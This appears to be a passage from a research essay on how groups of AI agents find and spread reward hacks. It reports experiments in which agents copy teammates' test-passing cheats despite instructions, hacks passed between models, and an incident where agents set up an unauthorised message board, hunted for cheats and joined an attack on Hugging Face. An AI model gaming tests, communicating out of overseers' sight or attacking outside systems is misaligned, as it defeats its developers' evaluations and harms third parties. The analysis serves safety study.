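Testing a starting model one attempt at a time can understate what many copies of it will do together. A group makes more attempts, so it is more likely to come across a rare strategy. If its members can read one another's work, only one has to find the strategy and the rest can copy it. Finding and copying need separate evidence, because a group can be much better at one than the other.

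### The arithmetic of a group

The formula for the chance that a hack appears somewhere in a training run also applies to a group of agents. If each of $n$ agents has an independent chance $p$ of finding a strategy, at least one of them finds it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. An agent with a chance of 0.001 will almost certainly miss the strategy, but a group of 1,200 such agents has about a 70% chance of finding it. One agent that made 1,200 independent attempts would have the same chance.

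The group's advantage comes after one agent has found a strategy. In Lyu and colleagues' training runs, a hack's frequency rose rapidly only after it had earned hundreds of rewards, because each reward made it only slightly more likely. But an agent that reads about a strategy can use it immediately.

Sharing also helps agents find strategies that have several steps. In the earlier example of a three-step hack, where an agent has a 1% chance of finding each step, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of 1,200 agents working separately will complete it. If they share each step as they find it, about 12 agents will find the first step, everyone can continue from there, and the group is almost certain to finish within three rounds. But the agents have to recognise that a step is worth sharing before it has produced any reward.

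This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agents are independent, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and miss the same ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the task's wording suggests the strategy, and that each agent then has a 10% chance of finding it. Otherwise, none of them find it. An agent's average chance is still 0.001, but the group's chance is now 1% instead of 70%, and adding more agents would not raise it.

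### Copying too soon

Sharing can also make a group worse at searching. March showed this with a simulation in his 1991 paper on exploration and exploitation. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. Each starts with random beliefs about some of the facts and no view on the rest. The organisation has a code, a shared set of beliefs that starts out empty. In each period, a member who disagrees with the code on a fact adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability. The code moves towards the majority view among the members who have more correct beliefs than the code. Members don't observe the facts directly, so they copy the code's false beliefs along with its true ones.

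Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops. Over 80 runs, organisations whose members learned quickly from the code reached agreement sooner but ended up with a less accurate code. The code can improve only by learning from members who disagree with it, and fast learners give up their own views before the code has adopted the good ones. The code ended up most accurate when it learned quickly from members who learned slowly.

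A group that mixed fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. Before the group reached agreement, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so no member had a reason to learn slowly. When members learned quickly, replacing some of them with newcomers also improved the code, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced.

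How well a group searches also depends on which agents can see each other's work. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents searching for solutions to a complicated problem. Each agent copied its best neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change of its own. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else improved faster at first, but sparsely connected groups found better solutions in the end.

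*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2010) simulated an organisation divided into partly isolated subgroups. The organisation did best with a moderate number of links between subgroups, which let good ideas spread without making everyone alike too quickly. This held across different levels of problem complexity, staff turnover and environmental change.

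A group can therefore get stuck with a good method because its members have copied it so widely that nobody is looking for a better one, whereas the accountants got stuck because they lacked practice with the better method. Some isolation between members also limits the hot stove effect, because one member's bad first result with a method doesn't put the others off trying it.

In these simulations, copying early hurts a group because better answers remain to be found. If a loophole already earns the full reward, no strategy can earn more, so a group that copies it immediately loses no reward. But the agents' developers may miss out on an honest solution that a less connected group would have kept looking for.

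### Seeing a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) measured copying directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the plans for the experiments in advance. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which only code written to cheat could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

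Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to team membership. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading it, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who hadn't read it. In another experiment, 2 of 314 agents in teams of 7 or 256 cheated when the record was empty.

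The sentence didn't explain how to cheat, so it presumably made the agents more willing to use a method they could already work out. These experiments are therefore much better evidence about how strategies spread than about whether many agents can find strategies that one agent would miss.

Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models.

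| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even a low individual rate can therefore lead to a high rate in a team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them will. If that cheat is then marked as accepted in the record, most of the other agents may copy it.

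Not every model did. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that using it is allowed, and both seem to matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission made a difference, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated, so catching a cheat did not always undo the effect of seeing it.

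Seeing teammates fail also made agents more likely to cheat. When agents saw six teammates submit honest code that failed, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The theory of aspiration levels would predict this if an agent treats its teammates' failures as a sign that the ordinary method won't succeed.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the record marked any code as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When 64 planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

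Cheating spread somewhat further when the links were random than when an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other (34% compared with 26%). This is consistent with the work on isolated subgroups, but 12 networks are too few to be confident about the difference.

No agent's weights changed, so the agents were copying within a task rather than learning through training. The effect could outlast a single problem. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

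### From one agent's training to another agent's code

A hack that one model learns in training can also spread to models that never had that training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained four small open models on invented documents about how the test software worked, then used GRPO to train them for 500 steps on hard programming problems. The reward came from tests that a program could trick into reporting a pass, and all four models learned to hack them.

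The researchers then showed other models programs that one of the hacking models had written for different problems, and asked these other models to write their own. The table gives the share of new programs that were confirmed hacks when the examples came from a 14-billion-parameter hacking model.

| Model shown the examples | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
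| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A small model's training can therefore affect the behaviour of a much stronger one. How often other models copied a hack also depended on its form. The small model's hack looked like ordinary, reusable test code. A second model's hack was a short command with no obvious connection to the problem, and no model copied it in more than 28% of its programs.

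The ranking of companies' models is the reverse of Vaid's, where OpenAI's models copied and Anthropic's didn't. Neither ranking is likely to hold generally, because the two studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheat, and Vaid's instructions forbade cheating. A low rate of copying is also hard to interpret because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a model may simply be unable to recognise or reproduce a hack. That probably explains why most of the smaller models stayed near zero.

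They also tested whether a hack survives after the model that learned it is removed. Each agent in a chain saw passing programs from the agent before it. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. But on problems that the models solved honestly at most half the time, hacking persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the less popular hack became more common along the chain, and the programs justified it more often and more persuasively.

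A simple calculation based on their set-up explains why difficulty matters. Suppose each agent sees $k$ passing programs and a small share of these are hacks. Let $\theta$ be the chance that an agent hacks after seeing exactly one hack among the $k$, and let $u$ be its chance of passing honestly after seeing none. From one agent to the next, the share of hacks is multiplied by about

$$\frac{k\,\theta}{u}$$

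If $k$ is 5 and $\theta$ is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.56 on problems that agents solve honestly 90% of the time, so the hack dies out. On problems they solve honestly 30% of the time, the multiplier is 1.67, so the hack spreads. Similarly, GRPO favoured hacks on hard problems because few honest successes competed with them.

The invented documents had already taught the first models about the test software, so this study doesn't measure how likely a group is to discover a hack. Models trained with only the documents or only reinforcement learning passed on almost nothing.

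### Discovery at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of agents found and shared strategies that nobody had planted. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of these went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

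Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent proposed a cheat that would produce the expected answer to any of the tasks without solving the task. Another agent later confirmed that the cheat worked. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had.

The search took longer than the hour. The earliest agents in the records had started about a day before, and agents on a smaller board, set up about five hours earlier, were already discussing the same idea. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the smaller one, so agents seem to have thought of communicating this way at least twice.

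We also can't infer much from the speed about how likely any one agent was to find the cheat. If each of 20,000 independent agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. Like the other well-known cases, this one doesn't show how often large groups find such cheats.

Failure seems to have driven much of the search. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

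The agents then divided up the search for more cheats. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results might help the others. In March's simulation, slow learners likewise do worse themselves while mostly benefiting other members, and they have no incentive to learn slowly. Some of the agents searching for cheats volunteered for the risky experiments, and others recruited agents that had little of their budget left.

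A mistake also spread through the board, much as the members of March's organisation adopt the errors in its code. The agents had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the cheat from the first few hours would have earned full marks. The agents spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist.

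Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack on Hugging Face joined the attack, though some refused to take part. The investigators relied partly on AI agents to analyse the records behind these counts, and they warn that the AI agents they used made errors.

### What the model had already learned

The agents in July may not have started from scratch. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on this comes from OpenAI. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes grew into an earlier message board.

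OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to generalisation from training in which agents were meant to work together. Agents that had learned to collaborate with an official tool sometimes improvised a way to collaborate without one, and OpenAI found that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the main model involved, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also tried to probe the surrounding computer systems more often, and some of these attempts earned reward.

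OpenAI reached these conclusions by searching old records for behaviour it already knew about. It did not do a comparison run without the collaborative training. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

The events of early July fit this. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system on 6 July, which erased the old message board. Two days later, agents set up new boards by a different method. They could no longer copy earlier agents' messages, but the model kept what it had learned in training. OpenAI thinks this learning probably made agents more likely to come up with the idea of a message board.

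If rollouts can read one another's notes during training, copying can also speed up learning. Suppose one of the 256 rollouts in a training step finds a hack and posts it where the others can see it. If 94% of them used it, as in Vaid's experiments, that step would contain about 240 rewarded hacks. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, where rollouts couldn't communicate, hacks began to increase rapidly after they had been rewarded 234 to 804 times, which took dozens of steps or more.

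This comparison is rough. The copying rate comes from different models, and 240 rewards in one batch change the weights less than 240 spread over many steps. GRPO also gives each success only a small advantage when nearly every rollout in a group succeeds. And a policy trained this way might learn to look for notes from other agents rather than to produce the hack unaided. That habit would give it access to any loophole another copy had found and shared.
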